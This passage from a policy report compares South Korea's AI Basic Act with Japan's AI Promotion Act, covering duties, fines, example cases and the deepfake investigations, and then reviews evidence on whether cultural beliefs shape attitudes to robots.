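- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments with a major effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loans
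- the main operation of vehicles and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect people, such as who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils in nurseries and schools

The government can add fields by decree but has added none. Household robots are not on the list, though one could qualify by doing a listed job.

To count as high-impact, an AI system must be used in a listed field and its effect must be serious, as the lawyer Lee Geun-woo explains in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026). The ministry considers how far the harm could spread, how severe and frequent it would be, what happens if the AI malfunctions, and how much a person really intervenes. Software that corrects spelling in job applications is therefore not high-impact, but software that ranks the applicants probably is. A manager's signature doesn't necessarily change this, because the manager may simply copy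 the ranking, in which case the software has in effect made the decision.

The company must apply the test itself before launching the product. Lee Geun-woo advises companies to write down their reasons even when they conclude the product isn't high-impact, since otherwise they can't prove they checked. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry, which has 30 days to answer and can extend the deadline once by another 30 days.

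If the product is high-impact, the company must:

1. make and follow a risk-management plan;
2. prepare to explain the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and an outline of its training data, as far as technically possible;
3. protect users;
4. have a named person supervise the system;
5. keep records of all this for five years.

The company must also publish the main points on its website, leaving out trade secrets. Companies are supposed to "make efforts" to assess the effect on people's basic rights, but the assessment is not mandatory. Public bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed, so a firm that sells to city governments has a practical reason to do the assessment.

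### Agents, inspections and fines

The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects people in Korea. A company with no Korean address must appoint a domestic agent if its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, if its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won, or if it averaged at least a million users a day in Korea. The agent deals with the ministry's questions and submits safety reports.

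The ministry can demand documents from a company that it suspects of breaking the rules, and can inspect it. It can then order the company to correct the problem or stop the service. According to the law firm Cooley, a company can be fined up to 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars) for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint an agent, refusing an inspection, or disobeying an order. The fine for disobeying an order is important because most of the other duties carry no fine of their own. A company with no risk-management plan for its high-impact AI, for example, can be fined for that only if the ministry orders it to write one and it refuses.

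Thirty million won is a very small sum for such companies. One with annual revenue of 1 trillion won takes in that much about every 16 minutes. It is also less than a third of what the privacy commission made Scatter Lab, a start-up, pay in 2021.

Seungmin Helen Lee gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos of people into sexually explicit ones. The AI Basic Act would have required xAI to label the pictures, but the women in them would have had to rely on other laws, mainly the one under which a person who makes sexual deepfakes to distribute them can get five years in prison.

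### A hospital and a foreign model

Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for tumours in lung scans. A Korean firm developed it using a general AI model from an American company that has no office in Korea. The software highlights suspicious areas, and a doctor decides what to do.

The software is a medical device that can affect whether someone lives, so it is very likely high-impact. The duties then fall as follows.

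| Party | Role under the Act | What it owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | AI developer | Risk management and reports if its model meets the Article 32 test; a domestic agent if it is large enough | The ministry |
| | | An effort to supply information about the model | The Korean firm |
| Korean firm | Provider of a product that uses another company's AI | Notice that the product uses AI, an explanation of its results, and user protection | The hospital and its doctors |
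| | | A prior check of whether the product is high-impact, a risk plan, a supervisor and records | The ministry can inspect these |
| Hospital | User | Nothing under the AI Basic Act | Nobody |
| Patient | Affected person | Nothing | Nobody |

The original idea was to protect people affected by AI from the companies that develop it and the organisations that use it. Park shows that the ministry changed this through its decree and guidelines, without amending the Act. In the ministry's version, companies that supply AI protect their "users", who include professional customers such as hospitals. A Korean firm that sells an AI product to a hospital must therefore tell the hospital that the product uses AI, which the hospital presumably already knows, but neither has to tell the patient.

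Article 3 sets out a general principle that affected people, such as patients, should be able to get a meaningful explanation where this is technically and reasonably possible, but companies face no fine for ignoring it. The decree also lists patients as an example of a group to consider in impact assessments, which are voluntary.

The Korean firm must be ready to outline the training data, but the American company that trained the model only has to make an effort to help. The lawyer Lee Geun-woo recommends that the contract give the firm a right to the developer's documents. A start-up with 20 employees may find it hard to negotiate such a right with one of the largest AI companies in the world.

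It is less clear whether the American company also has high-impact duties, because it made a general model that someone else turned into a medical product. Korean business groups want the law to state that whoever changes the use takes on the duty to manage the risk. Medical software firms may already have done much of the required work, because a firm that takes equivalent measures under the Digital Medical Products Act automatically meets the corresponding duties under the AI Basic Act. The decree also counts a provider's high-impact duties as met when the developer has fulfilled them.

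If the software misses a tumour and the doctor relies on it, the AI Basic Act does not determine who pays. The patient would have to sue under ordinary medical or product liability law, where the firm's five years of records could be useful evidence.

Park thinks the ministry's approach gets responsibility backwards by making developers protect sophisticated customers who often control how the system is used. The national committee seems to agree at least partly, since it calls for amendments in its action plan to deal with the problem.

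### The first year

In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean start-up support group, 98% of 101 AI start-ups said they weren't prepared for the Act. At least one lawmaker had suggested waiting until 2029. The ministry refused to suspend the Act's duties but promised to apply them flexibly and suspend fines, as Choonsik Yoo reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025).

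During a grace period of at least a year, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The Act's duties have applied since 22 January 2026, so a company that ignores them is still breaking the law, though it is unlikely to be penalised before 2027.

Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 mostly concern the promotion of AI. Public bodies must now consider AI products first when they buy goods and services, and the government must support people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook notes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026) that the government also created a procedure for confirming that something is an AI product for public procurement. This procedure is separate from asking the ministry whether a product is high-impact, although managers could easily confuse the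 two.

Lawmakers kept proposing amendments. An Se-jun counted nine bills between 22 June and 3 August in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). Besides the proposals by Ahn and Kim Sung-won, the bills included one that would require companies to set limits on what AI agents may do and another that would remove the labelling duty when AI only helps with simple editing such as colour correction. A third would extend the high-impact AI category to systems that assign and manage workers after hiring.

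The AI Basic Act was only one of many AI bills. From the start of the current parliament in 2024 to 19 October 2026, lawmakers introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. On 6 November 2026 the national committee therefore adopted a rule for all ministries, which Kim Dong-won reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026). If the AI Basic Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, ministries should amend that law or its decrees before writing a new law.

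For ordinary companies, the committee wants to clarify current duties before adding others. However, it wants to consider a separate law for defence and national security, which the Act doesn't cover, and left open the possibility of one on AI data centres. It also promised fast legislation if AI misuse becomes a real danger to people's lives or rights and existing law isn't enough to address it.

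The rule is sensible because a delivery robot in Korea already has to comply with at least four laws. But it guides ministries and does not bind parliament, whose members can still introduce any number of bills.

### Where high-impact begins and ends

High-impact AI was the second most common subject at the help desk, with 117 queries. Digital Today reported that in January 2026 the government applied the transport category only to cars that can operate without a human driver in at least some conditions (Level 4 and above). Companies doubted that the category would stay so narrow.

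Ten months later, people still disagreed about basic cases. At a forum in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won asked whether the category for hiring and loans also includes setting insurance premiums, automatic investment and personnel decisions other than hiring. The law gives hiring and loans only as examples, so each of these three uses may or may not be covered. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, had asked in October about software that searches for new drugs or predicts whether they are toxic, according to the Busan Ilbo. The guidelines exempt research tools, but drug companies weren't sure the exemption covered theirs.

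Kang's best example was about the word "provide". Suppose a bank develops its own AI and uses it internally to decide on loans. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, so it isn't an AI business and needn't tell applicants that AI assessed them. Applicants who don't know about the AI can hardly challenge it. According to Kim Dong-won's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026), Kang did not think this was the right reading but wanted the law to rule it out.

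The business federation wants almost the opposite on in-house AI. One of its 19 requests was to treat internal systems, including those shared by affiliated companies, differently from services for outside customers. The two positions are compatible because the federation accepted that high-impact systems should not get this treatment. The bank could get an exemption for a program that summarises its meetings, but not for one that decides on loans.

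At the same forum, Jeong Jun-hwa, a parliamentary researcher, discussed AI agents and physical AI, which includes robots. An agent can take many steps in a few seconds, and afterwards it may be impossible to tell which one went wrong. Jeong wanted companies to keep records that could be used to reconstruct an accident, and to decide in advance which actions need human approval. The Act also has too little on compensation and on dividing responsibility between a developer and an operator, particularly when a later update causes the fault. Financial News (2026) had already reported in May that the Act had no provisions for physical AI because its drafters had not expected it. The omission is odd because South Korea had had a Robots Act since 2008, though a different ministry was in charge of it.

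Most companies would rather have clear rules, although vague ones leave them room to argue. Choi told Financial News that "what is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation". The ministry has been slow to clarify the law. It published a draft notice on the duties for high-impact AI in March 2026 and one on safety for the largest models in July, but had finalized neither by late October.

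### "All roar, no bite"

The harshest criticism came before the Act took effect. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025), privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min concluded from the ministry's first draft decree that the government had made the law's regulatory side largely symbolic. It had postponed the fines, which were already tiny, added no fields to the high-impact list, and set the compute threshold ten times higher than Europe's. Min also objected that a company using AI could rely on the developer's compliance, and that only very large foreign firms would need an agent. The addition of "Strategy" to the committee's name also suggested that growth mattered more than oversight.

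The ministry did not really deny this. In its November 2025 press release, it said it had focused on promotion over regulation and kept requirements to the necessary minimum. It defended the threshold as consistent with American practice and the grace period as time for companies to prepare. It also offered them advice and money towards the cost of certification and impact assessments. The strongest point in its favor is that it rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, though suspending them would have been easy and popular with industry.

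Min is right that the fines are too low to deter a large company, and ending the grace period won't change that. The ministry's power to stop a service could matter much more, because a company that loses its Korean customers for a month loses far more than 30 million won. But the fine for disobeying a stop order is also at most 30 million won. A Korean firm would probably obey anyway, since it depends on the government for grants, data and public contracts. A foreign company with none of these has less reason to obey.

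The agent rule covers more companies than Min implies. A foreign company needs an agent if it meets any one of the three size tests, and one of those tests is 10 billion won of AI revenue (under 7 million dollars), which is not much for an established AI firm.

Min expected Korea's privacy law, whose enforcement agency has real powers, to provide serious oversight of AI. The Iruda case supports this, though the privacy commission could do nothing about the chatbot's insults. The commission would have similar trouble with a diagnostic tool that misses tumours but handles patients' data lawfully.

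## Japan's AI Promotion Act, 2024 to 2026

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, five months after South Korea's passed the AI Basic Act. The Japanese law has no fines and places most of its duties on the government, so it departs only partly from the advice of METI's experts, who in 2021 had recommended against a general binding law on AI. By November 2026, however, the government was planning to add penalties.

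### Why Japan wanted a law

According to Habuka's *Japan Shifting AI Strategy* (2025), binding AI rules seemed imminent in most large developed economies in early 2024. President Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI, and the EU was about to pass its AI Act. In May 2024, a Japanese government team produced 「AI制度に関する考え方」について (2024), a paper on when soft law was enough and when binding rules might be needed. An expert study group met seven times starting in July, heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, and published an interim report on 4 February 2025.

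According to the official summary of the interim report, many people in Japan were worried about AI, and the country lagged behind others in developing and using it. The experts wanted to make AI more transparent and trustworthy so that people would use it more. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing laws were enough to make AI safe to use.

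Companies were cautious too. According to OECD figures for 2024, which the government later cited, the rate of AI use in staff evaluation was 90% in the United States, 36% in the EU and 11% in Japan. This is a narrow measure of AI use, and some employees may prefer not to be evaluated with AI.

People had also misused generative AI in some well-publicised cases. In November 2023 a fake video of Prime Minister Kishida making obscene remarks spread online. In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested a man who had used chatbots to help write ransomware, despite having little technical training.

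The study group proposed a central body to direct AI policy, a national strategy, and guidelines in line with the Hiroshima process. It also proposed that the government investigate and then give advice. Existing laws would continue to cover services such as finance and energy. Habuka read the proposals as a sign that Japan favoured light regulation.

Ministries could already write guidelines and question companies, so the need for a statute isn't obvious. According to Cabinet Office slides from November 2025, the official reason was that criminal law and industry-specific laws were not enough to promote AI and deal with its risks. The statute put a permanent body above the ministries, required them to plan together and gave investigations a legal basis. It did much less to address the public's doubts about whether the law could make AI safe.

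### What a company must do

The Act has 28 articles. Its purpose under Article 1 is to promote AI research and use in order to improve people's lives and the economy, according to the English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). Article 2 covers technology that artificially replaces human abilities such as cognition, inference and judgement, so it includes software whether or not that software controls a machine.

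The principles in Article 3 are mostly about keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan, making its industry competitive and leading international cooperation. One principle, on harm, requires the government to take measures such as ensuring transparency, because misuse of AI can help criminals, leak personal information or infringe copyright.

Under the Act, the national government must make and carry out AI policy and use AI in its own work. Local governments plan measures suited to their areas, and universities and research institutes should try to do research and train specialists. Citizens should also try to learn about AI and cooperate with official policy.

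Article 7 is in effect the only article addressed to companies, as the law firm One Asia Lawyers notes in its newsletter on Japan's AI legislation (2026). It has two parts:

- Companies that develop, sell or use AI should *try* to use it actively to become more efficient and create new industries.
- They *must* cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act.

The first part is an unusual duty for a law meant to calm fears about AI. An insurance company would arguably fall short of it by refusing to use AI at all, but might still meet it if it used AI carelessly.

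The second part matters more because Article 16 has the government collect information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. If officials ask a developer how it prevents users from making sexual pictures of real people, the developer has to cooperate, which presumably means answering. If they advise it to add a filter, it is less clear whether cooperating means adding one.

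Under the Act, a company that refuses to cooperate faces no fine, and officials cannot search its offices, order it to change the product or shut the service down. They can ask again, warn the public, or pass what they know to an authority with powers under another law. The Act has no explicit provision for naming uncooperative companies, but Article 16 allows the government to provide information and take "other necessary measures", so the government could probably name them. Korea's science ministry can inspect a company and order it to stop a service, though the fine for disobeying is small.

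As in Korea, refusal could still hurt a company that depends on the government. By July 2026, 180,000 officials were using the government's AI platform. A firm that hopes to supply it has good reason to answer letters from the Cabinet Office.

The Act's text doesn't mention foreign companies, but the parliamentary debates indicated that it should apply to them too, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. If it does, foreign companies have the same duty to cooperate as Japanese ones and likewise face no fine for refusing.

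### Ministers and guidelines

The AI Strategic Headquarters was established on 1 September 2025, when the last parts of the Act took effect. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet approves, and coordinates the ministries. Under Article 25 it can request documents and explanations from public bodies. It can also ask private companies for help when it finds this particularly necessary, but it cannot compel them.

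Every cabinet minister is a member of the headquarters, so it has a lot of authority but little time. The minutes of its third meeting, on 19 December 2025, show that it adopted the government's guidelines and the draft of the first basic plan in ten minutes, without changing either. Officials in the Cabinet Office and an expert panel do most of the work.

Article 13 requires the guidelines, which set out how to develop and use AI properly. They follow international norms such as the Hiroshima principles. Unlike the business guidelines, they address ordinary citizens as well as companies. Officials consulted the public twice, for a week each time, and received 352 comments on an outline and 377 on the full draft. Individuals sent more than four-fifths of the comments.

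Some respondents wanted fines and compulsory labels on AI-generated content, complaining that officials had asked companies in the draft to make such content identifiable only "as necessary". Others thought that tracing the owners of huge amounts of training data would be too expensive and that companies should decide for themselves. One respondent welcomed what officials had added between the outline and the draft, including more on the sources of training data. Labels remained voluntary. People who answer a government consultation within a week are not typical of the public, but the comments suggest that guidelines alone had not reassured everyone.

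In August 2026 the government released draft rules, also not legally binding, that urge AI companies to disclose how they collect training data, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.

### A picture from a graduation album

Suppose a young man uploads an 18-year-old classmate's photo from their graduation album to a foreign website that uses AI to undress people in pictures. He posts the result in a group chat, and it spreads. Three Japanese authorities could become involved.

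| Authority | What it can do about the website | What it can do about the young man |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office, on behalf of the headquarters | Ask questions, give advice and warn the public | Very little |
| Police | Investigate, but they need foreign help to search premises or arrest anyone abroad | Arrest him if the posted picture is obscene or defamatory |
| Personal Information Protection Commission | Demand a report, then recommend or order changes if the company misuses personal information | Nothing, because he is not a business |

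The Cabinet Office would probably start by writing to the website's operator. If the operator didn't reply, the Office's most useful step might be to identify the cloud company hosting the site and tell it what its customer is doing. The Act gives the Office no power over the cloud company either, but a large provider has more to lose than an anonymous website operator.

Japanese police can act against sexual deepfakes, but mainly against the person who posts them. In October 2025 Tokyo police arrested a man suspected of making sexual deepfakes of famous women and posting them online. They could do this under the obscenity law, which long predates generative AI. That law doesn't normally cover someone who makes such a picture of an adult and keeps it private. If the person pictured is under 18, the child pornography law might also apply, although it is unclear how far it covers partly AI-generated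 pictures.

The privacy commission's powers come from the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, which counts a photo of a recognisable person as personal information. The law can apply to foreign companies that serve people in Japan. A company that disobeys an order from the commission can be fined up to 100 million yen, though collecting the fine would be harder if the company runs a website with no staff or property in Japan.

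Parliament amended this privacy law in 2026. Companies will be able to share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development that counts as producing statistics. A hospital could, for example, supply scans to train a diagnostic model without asking each patient. According to the draft of the second basic plan (2026), companies that break the conditions would have to pay new surcharges. The undressing website probably could not use the exception, because it produces fake nudes of particular people rather than statistics.

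### The first investigations

The government began its first two investigations under Article 16 before the headquarters existed. One covered AI that produces sexual deepfakes, and the other covered AI used in recruitment and staff evaluation.

In the first investigation, officials examined about 50 websites that had reportedly been able to make sexual deepfakes. Only a few still could, because cloud providers had responded to breaches of their terms of service by cutting the others off or telling them to disable the function. Downloadable programs were harder to deal with, because cloud providers cannot turn them off once someone has downloaded them. According to the Cabinet Office's report on the two investigations, there are at least 10,000 such programs that generate images or video. Some could make sexual deepfakes, and online manuals made them simple enough for secondary school pupils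 to use.

A charity that helps victims told officials that the targets were shifting from celebrities to ordinary people. Cases had risen in March and April, possibly because people were misusing graduation albums. Officials admitted that they probably couldn't see the full extent of the problem, because most of the pictures circulate in closed online groups.

The second investigation found no major problems. In one survey of people in their early twenties who had looked for work, 22% had been interviewed by AI. Several leading developers told officials about their measures to keep their systems fair, and several employers said that people made the final decisions. But newer interview systems might have weaker safeguards, and a few conversations with developers and employers were unlikely to identify applicants whom the software had unfairly marked down.

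Neither investigation ended in a public reprimand. Officials promised to keep watching and to consider further measures if necessary.

### Two basic plans in seven months

The cabinet approved the first plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. In it, the government acknowledged that people in Japan did not yet use AI much in daily life or work, and that investment was falling further behind other countries each year. The government wanted Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Ministries would use AI themselves, make more data available, support domestic models and train specialists.

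The government promised to investigate deepfakes under Article 16 and to roughly double the staff of the Japan AI Safety Institute. The benchmark was the British equivalent, which had about 200 people. Ministries would also consider who should pay when AI causes an accident.

The government had expected to revise the plan about once a year, but the cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July 2026, after less than seven months. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) attributes the early revision to rapid technical progress and reports that officials were particularly concerned about cyberattacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government promised to carry out Article 16 investigations more quickly, expand public advice for people harmed by AI, and keep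 reviewing its AI rules, including the Act.

Robots are important in both plans, mostly as products to develop and sell. Under the first plan, the government would create public demand for AI robots and help companies introduce them. The second adds Japanese-made AI models for controlling robots, support for manufacturers and stronger supply chains for motors, sensors and other parts. It refers to a separate AI robotics strategy from March 2026 and projects that public and private investment in physical AI, especially robots, will total 10.5 trillion yen by fiscal 2040.

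Japan's main reason for promoting AI is still the shortage of workers. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has fallen by about 15 million in 30 years. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by an average of 17.2%, equivalent to about 12 million workers. The estimate appeals to a government that has no other clear source of that many workers, but like earlier robot forecasts, it depends on people buying the machines.

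The AI governance sections of the two plans cover deepfakes, cyberattacks, disinformation and AI agents but don't mention robots, so robot makers still depend on product safety standards. Work on liability has not advanced much either. In the draft of the second plan, the government intended to "continue to consider" how to divide responsibility for harm, twenty years after METI's robot study group asked for more work on the subject.

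### Can publicity stop a reluctant developer?

Supporters of the Act argue that companies care about their reputations, that other laws already cover the worst conduct, and that stricter rules would discourage the investment Japan lacks. One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to assume they can ignore AI governance because the Act has no penalties. Critics reply that a foreign developer with little to lose in Japan can ignore the government's inquiries.

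Cloud providers shut down most of the deepfake websites without a government order, which offers some support for the Act's defenders. But the providers were enforcing their own contracts and acted before officials published anything, and the developers had not stopped voluntarily.

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 was an early test of Japan's approach with a large foreign company. After its release in autumn 2025, users made many videos with characters that closely resembled those in Japanese anime, and the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised to give rights holders more control. OpenAI wanted to work with studios, which gave it commercial reasons to agree, so the case is weak evidence of how companies without those reasons would respond.

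Grok's sexual images of real people were a better test of the Act. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X, the social network on which Grok runs, to make immediate improvements and sent it written questions about how it prevented such images, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). On 16 January the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said that X had not responded. She promised to consider every option, including legal measures, if nothing improved, Reuters reported in *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

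Grok's developer had announced restrictions two days earlier. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) attributes this to widespread criticism. Japan may have contributed, but other governments had pushed harder. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom (2026) had opened a formal investigation on 12 January under a law that allows very large fines. X changed the product but did not answer Japan's letter, roughly as the critics would have predicted.

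Fines would not necessarily have solved the problem. Months later, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The developer removed the ones WIRED had found. Britain's stronger law had not prevented these deepfakes either. But if a company stopped cooperating, the Cabinet Office could mainly send another letter, while Ofcom could keep investigating.

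### The penalties proposed in November 2026

The government moved closer to the critics' position during 2026, mainly because of the most powerful AI models. In May the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed stronger oversight, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*. In July the government decided to set up a council to overhaul the legal framework for AI.

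On 11 November a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures and report to the government. Officials could issue recommendations and then orders, with penalties for disobeying an order (日本時事新聞, 2026). The government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill on 27 November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). Companies would also have to report serious accidents, and one aim of the plan is to deal with AI that gets out of control, according to IT之家's summary of a Kyodo report (2026).

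The proposed penalties are fines of up to 100 million yen for companies and up to a year in prison for individuals, according to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026). Officials could also inspect companies with inadequate safety measures. The rules would cover foreign developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The maximum fine, about 628,000 dollars, is roughly thirty times Korea's, but any company able to train such a model could still afford it. As in Korea, the orders may therefore matter more than the fines.

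The bill is an outline, and parliament may change it. As proposed, it would address critics' concerns about the most capable AI but leave much of the Act as it is. It would probably not help the woman in the graduation photo, because a website can undress people in photos with an old, fairly weak model well below any threshold for high performance.

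## Did cultural beliefs about machines shape the rules?

Many writers explain South Korean and Japanese robot policy by culture. They argue that Shinto, Buddhist or Confucian ideas and comics such as *Astro Boy* lead people in both countries to see robots as companions. On this view, their governments therefore write rules that welcome machines, while Western governments write rules out of fear. In a popular example, the MIT Press Reader's *What America Could Learn From Asia’s Robot Revolution* says that the apocalyptic story Americans tell about robots and AI "simply doesn't exist in Asia".

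The cultural explanation is right only if people in South Korea and Japan hold distinctive beliefs about machines, those beliefs make them friendlier to robots, and that friendliness changed what officials wrote. The evidence gets weaker at each step.

### Spirits, roles and pumps

Techno-animism is the claim that religious or folk traditions make people more inclined to treat machines as having a spirit or inner life. The philosopher Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), traces the word to a 1983 essay by Takuji Okuno and the idea to a 1973 speech by the anthropologist Tadao Umesao to industrial designers in Kyoto. Umesao argued that the gods had once lived in plants and animals and had now moved into buildings, machines and tools as well. As evidence, he cited the New Year decorations that Japanese people hung on their cars and the rice cakes they offered to the television.

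Kitano makes the most careful version of the cultural argument in *‘Rinri’*, a 2006 article named after the Japanese word for ethics. In its older Confucian sense, *rinri* means the reasonable way to keep human relationships in order, and people behave well by fulfilling their roles in those relationships. Kitano connects this idea to the belief that a tool gains a spirit by working alongside its owner. People in pre-modern Japan often marked a tool with the owner's name and the date of first use. On this view, a robot that serves a household for years could also gain a place in the household's relationships, though only through its owner. In December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for the robot's safety and the industry's success.

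Kitano conceded that safety ordinances "will not state the animistic point of view". He expected an indirect effect, in which people would accept robots more easily and officials would therefore have less trouble writing practical guidelines. This version of the argument is worth testing because it implies something about how quickly and easily the rules came.

Frédéric Kaplan, who worked on robots for Sony, argued in 2004 that Westerners use machines to explain themselves, as when the pump became a model for the heart. Each new thing a machine can do then threatens their sense of being special. Japanese culture, he argued, distinguishes less strictly between the natural and the artificial, so building a humanlike machine is a way to discover the laws of nature. *The influence of people’s culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) summarises this argument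 before testing whether the Japanese are fonder of robots.

Engineers also use culture to explain Japanese attitudes to robots. In *Humanoid Robots, and the Culture and History of the Japanese People*, Atsuo Takanishi (2011), whose laboratory helped develop the humanoid robot Kiyomori, adds mechanical dolls, comics and a habit of gratitude towards things to the explanation.

### Korea needs a different story

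Most of this is about Japan and applies poorly to South Korea. Koreans knew Shinto mainly as something their Japanese colonial rulers forced on them before 1945. About 28% of South Koreans were Christian in the 2015 census, compared with roughly 1% of people in Japan. If Christianity made people uneasy about humanlike machines, South Koreans should be much more uneasy about them than Japanese people are.

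The Korean version of the argument therefore relies on Confucian thought, in which a robot could fit into the household as a helper with a fixed rank. Korea also has its own cartoon robot, Taekwon V, from 1976. But even the Confucian argument usually comes from a writer who was explaining Japan.

Some evidence suggests that Koreans and Americans imagine home robots differently. Lee, Sung and Šabanović (2012) asked 20 Koreans and 20 Americans to make a picture of their ideal home robot. Eleven of the Koreans wanted it "tender, friendly, and warm", and some drew robots that looked like a mother or a son. Seventeen of the Americans wanted something modern and functional. These preferences only partly support the idea that Koreans see robots as companions, because several of the Koreans' robots had control buttons on the chest or came with a remote control, and some could say little more than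 yes or no. Four Koreans accepted the robot as a friend, but only for children. One American planned to take the robot camping, and the Americans were more willing to give it full autonomy.

*Culturally Variable Preferences for Robot Design and Use* (Lee and Šabanović, 2014) reports a larger survey of 73 people in Korea, 99 in the United States and 46 in Turkey.

| | Korea | United States | Turkey |
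|---|---|---|---|
| Want robots in the home (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 2.78 | 3.76 |
| Want robots in hospitals (1 to 5) | 4.07 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| Robot as assistant | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Robot as servant | 56% | 34% | 34% |
| Robot as companion | 25% | 17% | 26% |
| Robots are just tools | 8% | 53% | 37% |

The MIT Press Reader's contrast between Koreans and Americans comes from the last row of the table. The Turkish results undermine the explanation that Shinto or Confucian tradition makes people more accepting of robots. Turkey is mostly Muslim and has neither tradition, but its respondents wanted robots at home and in hospitals almost as much as the Koreans did. Koreans were also more than twice as likely to want a robot servant as a robot companion. Lee and Šabanović found that neither religion nor exposure to robots in the media directly explained the national differences. They recruited a small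 sample by word of mouth, and most of the Americans lived in one university town, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

### Do the Japanese like robots more?

The evidence supports the first step of the cultural claim fairly well in Japan. Kureha cites two surveys in which Japanese students were more likely to agree that objects can have souls than British and Irish students in one survey and American students in the other.

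Believing that a thing has a soul doesn't mean liking it. In Japanese folklore, old tools that acquire spirits sometimes take revenge on people. Someone who hits a faulty television is in a way treating it as alive, but not kindly. Kureha also doubts that the tradition behind the theory was friendly. Whaling communities held memorial services for whales partly out of dread, and Japan's forests survived the early modern period because the authorities restricted logging and had trees replanted.

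Bartneck and colleagues gave a 14-question test of negative attitudes towards robots to 467 people from seven countries. About half came from universities and half from online groups for fans of the robot dog AIBO. On the questions about interacting with robots, where 1 is the least negative score and 5 the most, Americans averaged 1.49, Britons 1.67, Japanese 1.75 and Germans 2.10. Mexicans were far more negative at 3.64, but only 21 took part. On the questions about robots with emotions, the Japanese had the most negative average.

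Japanese respondents were significantly less negative than Germans and Chinese about interacting with robots, and the difference between them and the Americans could easily be due to chance. The result therefore doesn't prove that the Japanese dislike robots, though readers often cite it that way. It does count against the idea that the Japanese are uniquely fond of robots, especially since 81 of the 135 Japanese respondents came from the AIBO groups, so the sample included many enthusiasts.

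People may also give the answers they think their country expects. To get round this, *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) combined a questionnaire with a speed test. Participants used two keys to sort pictures and words as fast as they could. Someone who associates robots with unpleasant things will be faster when robots and unpleasant words share a key. The participants were 479 academics at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University.

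On the questionnaire, the Japanese men felt slightly warmer towards robots than the American men did (0.94 against 0.42 on a scale from −5 to 5), but both groups preferred people. On the speed test with pleasant words, the two countries scored almost the same. Both groups associated weapons more with robots than with people, and the Americans did so more strongly. This is the study's best support for the cultural claim, though the difference might also reflect Americans having seen more armed robots in the news. University staff don't represent any nation well, and 95% of the Japanese staff in the sample were men.

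Later studies have mostly had similar results. Kureha reports one comparison in which Japanese and European students were equally positive about robots, and another in which Koreans and Americans had strong images of robots, both good and bad, while the Japanese had weak ones. Humanoids may be the exception. Japanese participants liked them more than Europeans did in two studies, but a third found Americans more comfortable with them than the Japanese were.

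### Cheating a machine

People's behavior may reveal more than their answers to questions. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan played games for small sums of money with how 604 people had played in an earlier American experiment. Each participant played once, against either a person or an AI that the researchers described as sensitive to outcomes in a similar way to humans.

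In the trust game, the first player can either end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. Betraying that trust earns the second player 30 more points than cooperating, worth 60 yen in the Japanese version. In the other game, the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

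| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
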